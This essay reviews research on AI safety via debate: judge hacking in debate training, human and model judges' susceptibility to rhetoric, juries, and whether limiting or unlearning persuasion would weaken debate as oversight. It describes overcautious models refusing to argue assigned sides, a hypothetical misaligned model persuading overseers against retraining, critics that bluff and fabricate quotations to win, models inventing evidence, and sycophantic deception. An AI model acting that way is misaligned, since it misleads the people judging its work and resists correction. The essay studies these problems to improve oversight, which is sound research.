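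Other errors are harder to explain briefly. A critic might need to define an unfamiliar term, work through a counterexample and show why an apparent escape fails. With 150 words, it may have to leave out the step that would have convinced a careful judge. The limit applies only to critiques and rebuttals, so the generator can argue for its answer at length while the critic has to respond in a paragraph. Kenton and colleagues worry that this could keep out substantive criticism and let subtle flaws through. The critic can still reason privately at any length, so the limit restricts only how much it can explain to the judge.

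The critic learned to work out the truth more easily than it learned to persuade the judge of it. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do this fairly well, but when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

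### How much does the critic's honesty matter?

Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, debate has worked if the generator's answers are correct, even if the critic lies.

The results with a weakened judge give this view some support. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. This judge was easiest to hack without a critic, harder with one, and hardest when the generator could also rebut the critique. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The exchange helped train a better problem-solver even though the critic routinely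 bluffed and made up quotations, and the generator responded with capital letters and accusations.

In another test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. Its accuracy started much lower, but both with and without a critic it learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model might hold on to goals acquired in training much more firmly than it follows a prompt.

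Discarding the critic is also difficult because the generator and critic are the same model, so the model a company would release has also practised attacking correct solutions. Testing its accuracy on mathematics can't show whether this practice affects how it talks to users. Separate weights would keep the two roles apart but would double the memory needed for training.

### Why another experiment had more judge hacking

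Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics in a similar way in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this reward hacking got worse as training continued.

A generator can improve even as its judge gets worse, because it learns from which of its attempts score higher. Suppose an unfair critic lowers the score of a correct solution from 0.9 to 0.3, and that of a wrong one from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge now rejects both, but the correct solution still scores higher. The critic might eventually drive both to equally low scores, and then the generator would have nothing to learn from.

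Kenton and colleagues point to several differences in design. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and their model could already solve most of them and judge solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the problems were harder, the models were more capable, and training updated all of their weights. The models still had a lot to learn in both roles.

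This could explain some of the difference. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find and can win more often by inventing them. But the critic at Google DeepMind also hacked the judge on hard problems until the researchers limited its words, so easy problems can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

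The evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimized critic provided nearly all the benefit. The results may differ because Arcadia selected from a fixed set of drafts, whereas a generator in a long training run can gradually learn what a frozen critic misses. Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two competing solutions with no critic, which led to faster hacking than showing it one. Carro and colleagues, reviewing the training experiments in October 2026, still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

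### Restrictions that debate training already uses

The Google DeepMind experiment rewarded persuasion but blocked some ways to achieve it. Besides the word limits, there were instructions for the judge to ignore persuasive language. The judge also had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the generator might cite a theorem that didn't exist. The word limit and quotation tool in Khan's debates served the same purpose.

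Successful debate training therefore restricts persuasion. These rules limit what a debater can do in front of the judge but leave it free to become as good as it can at finding errors and arguing within the limits. The word limit is a crude rule because it cuts sound explanations as readily as padding. Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to find a less restrictive way to balance the game, because their critic needs room to explain real flaws but has so far used extra room to overwhelm the judge.

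## Do human judges follow the evidence or the rhetoric?

Language models judged the training debates, but debate's designers wanted the final judges to be people, or models trained to imitate them. The method therefore has to work when ordinary readers are the judges, even though a debater could exploit their shared biases.

### Judges who already have a view

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate a copy of itself about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). Each debate set a true statement against a false one. In one example, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic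 aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words. They relied on their greater knowledge and had no hidden documents. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers split 507 recruits among five versions of the experiment, so each version had only about 100 judges.

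Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used COVID-19, a subject on which people's beliefs are stronger. They surveyed 650 people about it and picked 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim that a firm believer in masks could easily get wrong was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters, who could cite sources, and the judges could question them between rounds. The researchers also used climate claims, but only with model judges.

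| Subject | Protocol | People right before | People right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar science | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In both experiments, people learned something from two opposed speakers and nothing, on average, from one. The 16-point gain in the first row is smaller than it looks because those judges started out worse than guessing. Tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, and only the last 7.6 points took them past that. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the same kind of questions right before reading any debate, probably because the facts were in its training data. Asking it would have been a better way to get the answers, but these questions only stand in for ones on which nobody has a model they can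 trust.

Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning correct beliefs. Rahman's judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for a falsehood, judges who had started out right were persuaded about half the time.

Debate was less effective at correcting people who were confident in a wrong answer. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, a third changed their minds after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy. Among sceptics, debate finished 4.7 points ahead of consultancy. Both differences may be due to chance. So there is good evidence that an opponent stops people from being talked out of the truth, and weaker evidence that it corrects firm false beliefs.

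Judges also had a better idea of when they were right after debates than after consultancies, where they heard a single speaker. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always reporting 50%. Khan and colleagues had also found that human judges were better calibrated in debate. In Carro's experiment, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of all verdicts.

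The results for weaker model judges were mixed. To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro's team told models to take either a correct or a mistaken general view of each topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever view it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the correct view and fell from 13% to 8% with the mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, however, rose from 4% to 20% with the mistaken view. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with no assigned view, dropped from 72% to 48%. The assigned views make these results hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to a mistaken view may only be following instructions. But this doesn't explain Gemma's drop, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with small models.

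Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That fits the earlier experiments with hidden stories. It would also explain why their human judges, who knew little about the topics, gained more than most of the models did.

### Rewriting one side's speeches

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested tricks deliberately, which none of the debaters above did. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, they gave one debater a trick to use and the other none. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. The judges hadn't read the stories, and the debaters had to stick to the facts in them.

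The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four styles. One was anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to the first information they receive. The others were fallacies (such as false dilemmas and straw men), professional-sounding jargon, and longer speeches. The researchers rewrote the honest side's speeches as often as the dishonest side's, so they could separate the effect of style from the effect of arguing for the truth.

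Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a model in which $\alpha$ sets how often people choose side A in an unaltered debate and $\beta$ is the pull of the rewriting. The average shift is

$$\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta)-\sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The result was 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If an unaltered debate were a toss-up, a side would win about 59% of the time when it used one of these styles and about 41% when its opponent did.

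The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The evidence therefore supports a general effect of presentation but doesn't show which style to ban. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their apparent advantage may have come from content.

The design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate, because people saw only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one language model. Liu and colleagues first tested each rewrite on six models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise they generated a new version.

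The second feature matters more. The opponent's speeches stayed as they were in the original debate, so a debater facing a false dilemma could not point out a third possibility. Debate protects its audience mainly by letting the opponent point out such flaws. The experiment therefore measured how rhetoric affects an audience when the opponent cannot respond to it.

However, the researchers only told a model to use each style. A model trained on thousands of human verdicts might learn much stronger persuasive techniques, possibly ones that nobody has named.

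Participants who noticed the biased style seem to have resisted it. The 88 who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants were asked about bias after they gave their verdicts, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. If noticing the bias does help people resist it, that would favor debate, since an opponent could point the bias out.

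Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu's team treats this as a substantial effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two where it spoke first may have been easier to solve. Carro's team avoided this problem by running each debate in both orders.

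Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the rest were right 46% of the time. In a detective story, physical evidence may point to the culprit more often than motive does.

### Advice with nobody to object

The most alarming recent results come from experiments with a single adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and let it make things up. The model defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some people, in two with others, and in none with the rest.

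When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust. They followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

True answers had little advantage over false ones. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4.5, the model won people over in 82% of the final conversations when it defended a false answer and 76% when it defended a true one, a difference that may be due to chance. These rates are high partly because the researchers picked the questions on which each person was least confident. They estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Across all the experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident of their own answer, presumably because they then knew enough to reject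 a bad argument. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

These experiments test advice rather than debate. The set-up is close to consultancy, since there was no second model with an incentive to expose a lie. In most conversations, the person exchanged only a few messages with the adviser before deciding, and conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

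If people could sense the truth of an argument without help, true answers should have won more often in Jones's study. Since they mostly didn't, the advantage true answers have in debates must come largely from the opponent and from evidence the judge can check. An opponent who argued badly would leave the judge in roughly the same position as Jones's participants. Even a good opponent only gives the judge a reason to question an answer, and doesn't reveal who was right, as the feedback in Jones's study did.

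People may also miss the reason for doubt when they look for it themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

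GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, while the freelancers were right 73% or 74% of the time after their research, depending on the group. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. The research made them more confident in the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as confirmation. Half of them also had a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. When experts reviewed the lists for answers GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards finding the error.

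A good opponent would show the judge the contradiction that these people failed to find. The same team had tested a small version of this with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read one short argument for each answer and 75% for the model alone. A single exchange of arguments therefore didn't beat simply accepting the model's answer, although a full debate with rebuttals might.

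Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method with human judges beat consulting a leading model that chooses its own answer. The experiments by Carro and Rahman didn't make this comparison, because their consultants argued for assigned answers that were wrong about half the time. In practice the judge will often know or guess which answer the model would give before the debate starts, and will lean towards it. Nobody has shown that debate can overcome this bias in people.

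### Would a jury be harder to fool?

If one judge has a blind spot, another may not share it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, called for solutions to judge hacking and proposed diverse juries as one, according to Carro and colleagues, who tested the idea.

Suppose three judges vote, each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right with probability

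$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the jury is right 65% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the jury is right only 43% of the time. A jury amplifies its typical member's lean, so it reduces scattered mistakes but makes widely shared ones worse. A rhetorical style that lowered the average judge's accuracy from 53% to 45% would lower this jury's accuracy by slightly more.

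Carro's team formed juries by reanalysing verdicts that people had already given. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, the juries were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest final accuracy of any method the team tried with people. With unweighted votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

Most of the 19-point rise came from the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading, so an ordinary vote added about one point and the weighting about three more. That gain from pooling is useful and takes very little effort. Pooling added much more in Khan's debates over stories.

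Discussion didn't make judges more accurate. Small groups of people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes and finished at 62.2% accuracy, about where they had started. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus. In panels made up of copies of one model, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Seven judges drawn from several models and given different personal backgrounds improved from 58% to 64% by deliberating. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't say which kind of variety mattered. Increasing the panel size from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

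*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting as an open question. A developer could give less weight to verdicts that a judge feels unsure about, or to judges whose confidence is usually misplaced. Either method works only while confident judges tend to be right. Consultancy made Carro's judges more confident without making them more accurate, and if a debater learned to do the same, the verdicts of the judges it fooled would count for more. Carro's debaters had no chance to find such weaknesses, because they argued for fixed statements and weren't trained on the verdicts.

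### When both sides use the same tricks

Rhetoric may not matter if both debaters are equally good at it, but this is untested because the researchers altered only one side at a time. Liu's statistical model would predict it, since the model scores a trick as +1 when side A uses it and −1 when side B does, so two equal tricks would cancel out.

It also matters what is supposed to cancel. As a simple picture, suppose a judge chooses the true answer with probability

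$$\sigma\left(wE+R_{h}-R_{d}\right)$$

Here $E$ is how much better the honest side's evidence is, $w$ is how much attention the judge pays to evidence, and $R_h$ and $R_d$ are how persuasive the honest and dishonest sides' rhetoric is. If both sides use the same rhetorical tricks, $R_h$ and $R_d$ cancel and neither side has an unfair advantage, but the judge's accuracy still depends on $w$. If $wE$ is 1, the judge is right 73% of the time. If long, jargon-filled speeches from both sides halve $w$, accuracy falls to 62%.

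On present evidence, equally skilled rhetoric from both debaters probably favours neither side but still makes the judge less accurate. The closest evidence comes from Khan's model judge, which became less accurate when the debaters could comment on their quotes, although both sides had the same freedom and skill. It is not known whether human judges would lose as much accuracy.

If a style is worth 8.6 points to whoever uses it, each debater gains by adopting it whatever the other does, and training will push both towards it. The honest debater can also tell the judge what the other side is doing. That could make the trick backfire, if judges believe the warning and dishonest debaters can't make equally convincing false accusations.

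An experiment could settle much of this by comparing debates in which neither side uses a rhetorical trick, only the honest side does, only the dishonest side does, or both do. Unlike in Liu's experiment, the debaters would have to answer each other's actual speeches. If judges were as accurate when both sides used a trick as when neither did, rhetoric would cancel out in the sense that matters for oversight. Researchers would need about 600 judges in each of those two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point drop in accuracy, while Liu's whole experiment had 369.

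Judges' accuracy alone wouldn't show why the honest side won. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat, et al., 2026) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. The programming set includes arguments that correctly reject a program but misidentify the error. With material like this, researchers could check whether a winning critic had found the real flaw or had only sounded as if it had. They could then train debaters to be more persuasive and see which kind of win becomes more common.

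## Would limiting persuasion weaken debate?

The case against suppressing persuasion in AI models rests on four premises:

1. Debate is a valuable form of oversight.
2. It needs models that argue well.
3. Limits on persuasion would make models argue worse.
4. No cheaper method could replace debate.

If all four hold, a developer who makes a model less persuasive also becomes less able to supervise it. No publication seems to defend the whole argument, but several defend parts of it. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than other remedies for reward hacking to keep working as models improve, because the model being trained helps the judge. Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires a model that has become good at debating. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that safety training makes open models refuse to argue, which they consider the main difficulty in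 using these models for debates.

Debate is promising, but nobody has shown that it can supervise a model far more capable than its judge. It kept a judge reliable during training on mathematics, and people judged more accurately after hearing both sides. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about backdoors in code. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger.

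### Is persuading the same skill as reasoning?

The case against limiting persuasion would be strongest if persuading and reasoning were one skill, because any limit that weakened a model's persuasion would then weaken its reasoning too. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, writing that effective persuasion is "inseparable from the production and evaluation of reasons", since a sceptical judge won't accept an answer without reasons.

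The researchers started with 35 prompts, each telling a debater to use a strategy such as rational argument, appeals to authority or emotional appeals. Models using these prompts debated stories that the judge couldn't see. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the weaker prompts and had a model write new variants of the others, for 20 generations. In one version of the experiment, they kept the prompts that won debates, and in the other, they kept the pairs of prompts that helped the judge reach the right answer. On new questions, the prompts selected for winning led to right answers at least as often as those selected for helping the judge, and their drop in performance from practice questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller.

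This suggests that rewarding persuasion can teach a debater something that rewarding correct verdicts does not. But the researchers changed only the prompts, not the models, and some of their question sets had as few as three questions. In one run, prompts based on rational argument led from early on until prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on a British political topic between people and language models. They ranked the debaters once using 9,702 comparisons by crowd workers, and again using a program based on a formal theory of argument, which determined the logical winners. The models dominated the crowd's ranking but did substantially worse in the formal one, where people remained competitive. Letting the models look up information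 or work in teams widened the gap. These results show that a debater can come across better than the logic of its arguments warrants, though the formal ranking doesn't measure truth, since a valid argument can start from a false claim.

Some persuasive skill is therefore separate from good argument, and a limit could in principle remove only the part debate doesn't need. Whether it does in practice depends on how the developer limits the model.

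### A debater that refuses its side

Refusals to users need not affect debaters in training. A behavioural limit leaves the ability to persuade in place, and a developer can add the refusals after debate training, leave them out of models it uses internally, or train them away. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned open models to overcome refusals, using example debate responses in which GPT-4o set out the reasoning before the argument.

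A model's refusal to argue for claims it believes are false becomes a problem if it carries over into debate. In their 2026 experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues told each debater that it could not concede and had to keep to its assigned view "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". A model that refuses in this way can't follow those instructions when it is assigned a view it believes is false.

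Suppose such a model faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and believes the right answer to 90 of them. On those 90, the copy assigned the wrong answer refuses or concedes, so the judge hears support only for the right one. On the other 10, the copy assigned the right answer refuses or concedes because it believes that answer is wrong, so the judge hears support only for the wrong one. The debate was meant to catch those 10 mistakes, but a judge who accepts whatever the model says will still be right 90% of the time, the same as without a debate.

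Most real refusals depend on the topic rather than on what the model believes. Suppose a company's safety team holds a debate about whether a coding agent can safely work without human review, and one debater has to argue that it can. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 already refused some of Kowal and colleagues' requests to argue for undermining human control, and a stricter rule might cover this debate too. The cautious side would then win by default, whatever the evidence. The company might be happy to err on the side of caution, but the verdict wouldn't help it learn whether the agent is safe.

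Debate can work without forced advocacy when one model proposes an answer and another checks it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution, so neither side had to defend something it believed to be false. The critic still helped the judge in three of the five pairings.

Whether this would work in training is less clear. Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw in some early runs, which might mean that a critic with no real objection didn't have to invent one. These runs did no better than training without a critic.

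### Models that argue against their own beliefs

If models argued badly for positions they don't believe, a judge would lose little when they refused to defend those positions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how well models argue for such positions, using moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 questions five times each. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief, and kept only the 145 questions on which all four models gave the same answer after rewording.

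In one set of debates, four models each argued both sides of every question against each of the others, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But the researchers also showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to find the arguments against the model's belief clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

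Carro and colleagues think the debate results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' views. It picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its debate verdicts, whoever was arguing, and the researchers suspect its prior beliefs played a large part. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the clearer arguments would have helped or misled a judge.

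Still, these models could argue well for something they didn't believe, and a judge who heard only their sincere arguments would miss some of their best ones. Letting models choose a side wouldn't guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's beliefs, the model often chose the side the judge seemed likely to favour. If both debaters could choose freely, they might both argue for the judge's existing view.

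### Limits that debate training would undo

Debate training consists of rewarding persuasion, so it conflicts with any effort to reduce that reward. If a developer's rule against rewarding persuasion covers all training, it forbids debate training. If the rule covers only the training before debate, debate training will probably undo its effect.

A model can gain a lot of persuasive skill quickly. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from. Cheng and You (2025) found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

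In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had two small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror, and each prosecutor earned more reward the further it moved the juror towards a conviction. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of convicting, one prosecutor raised that probability by 37 percentage points before training and the other by 49. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points.

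The researchers also tried training the models on examples free of fabrication and coercion before rewarding them for persuasion. Most of the benefit faded once the rewards began.

A limit on earlier training would therefore do little harm to debate, but it also wouldn't leave the developer with a less persuasive model.

### Taking the skill out of the model

The serious threat to debate is removing a model's ability to persuade, because an honest debater also has to choose evidence and explain it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, partly because they train to marshal large amounts of factual evidence quickly. Hackenburg's political chatbots also seemed to persuade largely by supplying facts, so reducing a model's persuasive power would probably damage its ability to find and present evidence.

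A debater's loss of skill doesn't necessarily make the judge less accurate, though. In Khan and colleagues' Elo model, accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's ratings when defending true and false answers. For example, a debater that starts with ratings of 100 and −100 and argues against a copy of itself has a gap of 200.

| What the removal costs | Rating for true answers | Rating for false answers | Judge is right |
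|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −100 | 76% |
| 100 points on each side | 0 | −200 | 76% |
| 150 points for truth, 50 for falsehood | −50 | −150 | 64% |
| 50 points for truth, 150 for falsehood | 50 | −250 | 85% |

Even if limits make models argue worse, they therefore don't necessarily weaken debate. Honest debaters would also have to lose more persuasive ability than dishonest ones. This could easily happen if the limits made models worse at choosing evidence, since poorly chosen quotes caused most of the wrong verdicts in Khan's human debates. A method that removed only showy language might instead hurt dishonest debaters more.

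No one knows whether persuasion could be removed so selectively. There seem to be no published experiments on unlearning persuasive ability, so the nearest evidence comes from attempts to remove other things that models do with language.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four small models. A method designed for knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. Toxicity needed its own method because the internal pattern that signals it changes from one layer to the next. Persuasion draws on facts, tone, structure and guesses about the listener, so a model's representation of it may be even more spread out. A developer would have to learn how models represent persuasion before trying to remove it.

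Unlearning can also badly damage a model. On one of the four models, the method for removing dangerous knowledge scored zero on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, probably because it left the model guessing on a general knowledge test.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model can lose a harmful way of influencing people and still debate. The study used two models that could often answer a question correctly but endorsed a user's wrong answer when a system prompt told them to please the user. One method trained the models to answer as if that instruction were absent. Deception fell from 50.4% of test questions to 2.5% in one model, and from 66.6% to 0.7% in the other.

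However, the models had learned to ignore instructions in general. They kept only 2 of 30 secrets, such as plans for a surprise party, compared with 27 or 28 before. One model had always obeyed an instruction to avoid commas, but now obeyed it 20% of the time. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed no damage. A developer who removed persuasion and then ran only these tests could easily miss the loss of a skill that debate needs.

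Tang and Khanna's final method largely fixed this. It trained the models to acknowledge the pressure in their private reasoning before answering honestly, and gave them practice following legitimate instructions. Deception stayed below 3%, and one model kept 28 of the 30 secrets while the other kept 25.

The ability to argue an assigned side also seemed to survive. Ten of the test prompts asked a model to debate a position or play devil's advocate, and every version the researchers tried on these prompts could still do it. But they checked only whether the model played its part, not how well it argued, and they didn't try the final method on these prompts. They were also trying to remove a habit of saying false things under pressure while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. Removing persuasive ability, by contrast, would target a skill that a devil's advocate also uses.

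The removal was also easy to reverse. After ten training steps on examples of deception, the rate of suspected deception in one model that had been through the final method rose from 2.9% to between 59% and 75%, depending on the examples. By contrast, 100 steps on honest answers to related questions brought back very little deception in the versions that Tang and Khanna tested. If persuasion behaves similarly, debate training might restore it quickly, because it rewards persuasive arguments. Debate would then still work after the removal, but the model would regain the ability the developer wanted to remove.

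### Could a short critique do the job?

Elasky and colleagues found that judges did as well with a single critique as with a full exchange, which makes a single critique the best candidate for a simpler substitute. A critic that can name an input on which a program fails needs very little rhetoric. If most oversight worked like this, developers could limit persuasion heavily and lose almost nothing.

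But the tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles, where a judge can check such an objection. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to subjects that are harder to verify. An objection to a research plan or a policy may depend on several facts and on how much weight each deserves. The critic then also has to explain why the objection matters. Rebuttals may also matter more in training, where they helped Kenton's weakened judge.

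Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger models' answers were harder to criticize, although larger models were also better critics.

Another simple method did worse. Kenton and colleagues had the generator write its solutions in short numbered steps for the judge, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training with a judge, then fell rapidly. They haven't compared debate with the main alternatives they mention, such as updating the reward model during training, so the claim that nothing simpler would work is still mostly a guess. It is probably false for tasks where one concrete counterexample settles the matter.

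### Persuasive debaters that stay in the laboratory

A developer could also keep its persuasive debaters in-house and release a model with limits on persuasion. This would work well if debate is used to settle particular questions, because staff could run the debates, judge them and publish only the conclusions. But people outside the company, such as hospitals or regulators, might want to hold their own debates about a model's answers, and they would have only the limited model to use.

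The plan is harder to carry out if debate is a training method, because the trained debater is then the model the company wants to release. Google DeepMind's generator and critic, for example, shared one set of weights.

Giving the generator and critic separate weights would solve only part of the problem. A company could then discard the critic and release a generator that hadn't been trained to attack correct solutions, but the generator would still have been trained to persuade, because it too is rewarded for convincing the judge.

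A developer could add refusals after debate training. These would stop most ordinary users, but anyone who got around them would have access to the full persuasive ability of a trained debater. Alternatively, the developer could train a new model on the debaters' final answers without showing it any of the arguments. That model would have no practice in winning debates, but it would also never have faced an opponent, so evidence that debate had made the original model honest might not apply to the new one.

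Keeping debaters in the laboratory also does nothing to protect the people who work there. If a misaligned model tried to talk its overseers out of retraining it, it would be arguing with the same people who judge its debates.

### Does debating make a model more persuasive elsewhere?

Shared weights are a serious problem only if a model that learns to win debates also becomes more persuasive in ordinary conversation. No one seems to have published a test of this. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work and list persuasion among the behaviours that debate might help reduce.

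The nearest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who trained models to act as prosecutors without an opponent. The models invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards when the juror was stubborn. The trained models also made up substantially more claims in two roles they had never practised, a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. So at least some bad habits carry over from one kind of persuasion to another, although a model that invents more doesn't necessarily persuade better.

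An opponent might change which habits a model learns, since a debater that invents evidence risks being caught. Arnesen's debaters learned to quote the story more. But Google DeepMind's critic learned to bluff despite having an opponent, and its training changed the same weights that the generator used.

A direct test would need three copies of one model, the first trained through debate, the second with a judge but no critic, and the third on true answers. Each copy would talk to people about subjects unrelated to its training, and researchers would measure how far opinions moved and how many of the copy's claims were false. If the debate-trained copy changed no more minds than the copy trained on true answers, a developer could train with debate and still release a model no more persuasive than usual. If it changed many more minds, developers who wanted the benefits of debate training would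 have to find a limit on persuasion that works on a model already trained to win debates.

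## Can persuasion be shaped so that truth gains more than falsehood?

Shaping persuasion means keeping a model's ability to persuade while making it work better for true claims than for false ones. The goal is to increase this truth advantage, which can grow even if the model becomes less persuasive overall. In debate, an opponent provides much of the advantage by objecting to false claims. A developer who wants to keep some of it when a model talks to people without an opponent first needs a way to measure it in that setting.

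### Measuring one speaker's truth advantage

Elo ratings require an opponent, so they can't rate a chatbot that talks to one person. The single-speaker score from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, which they call the agent score difference, can. The version in their experiments uses squared errors instead of logarithms, and it simplifies to

$$2\,(p_{T}-p_{F})$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. They come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add to 1. If the judge ends up 90% sure of whatever the model argues, the score is 0, because the model gains nothing by telling the truth.

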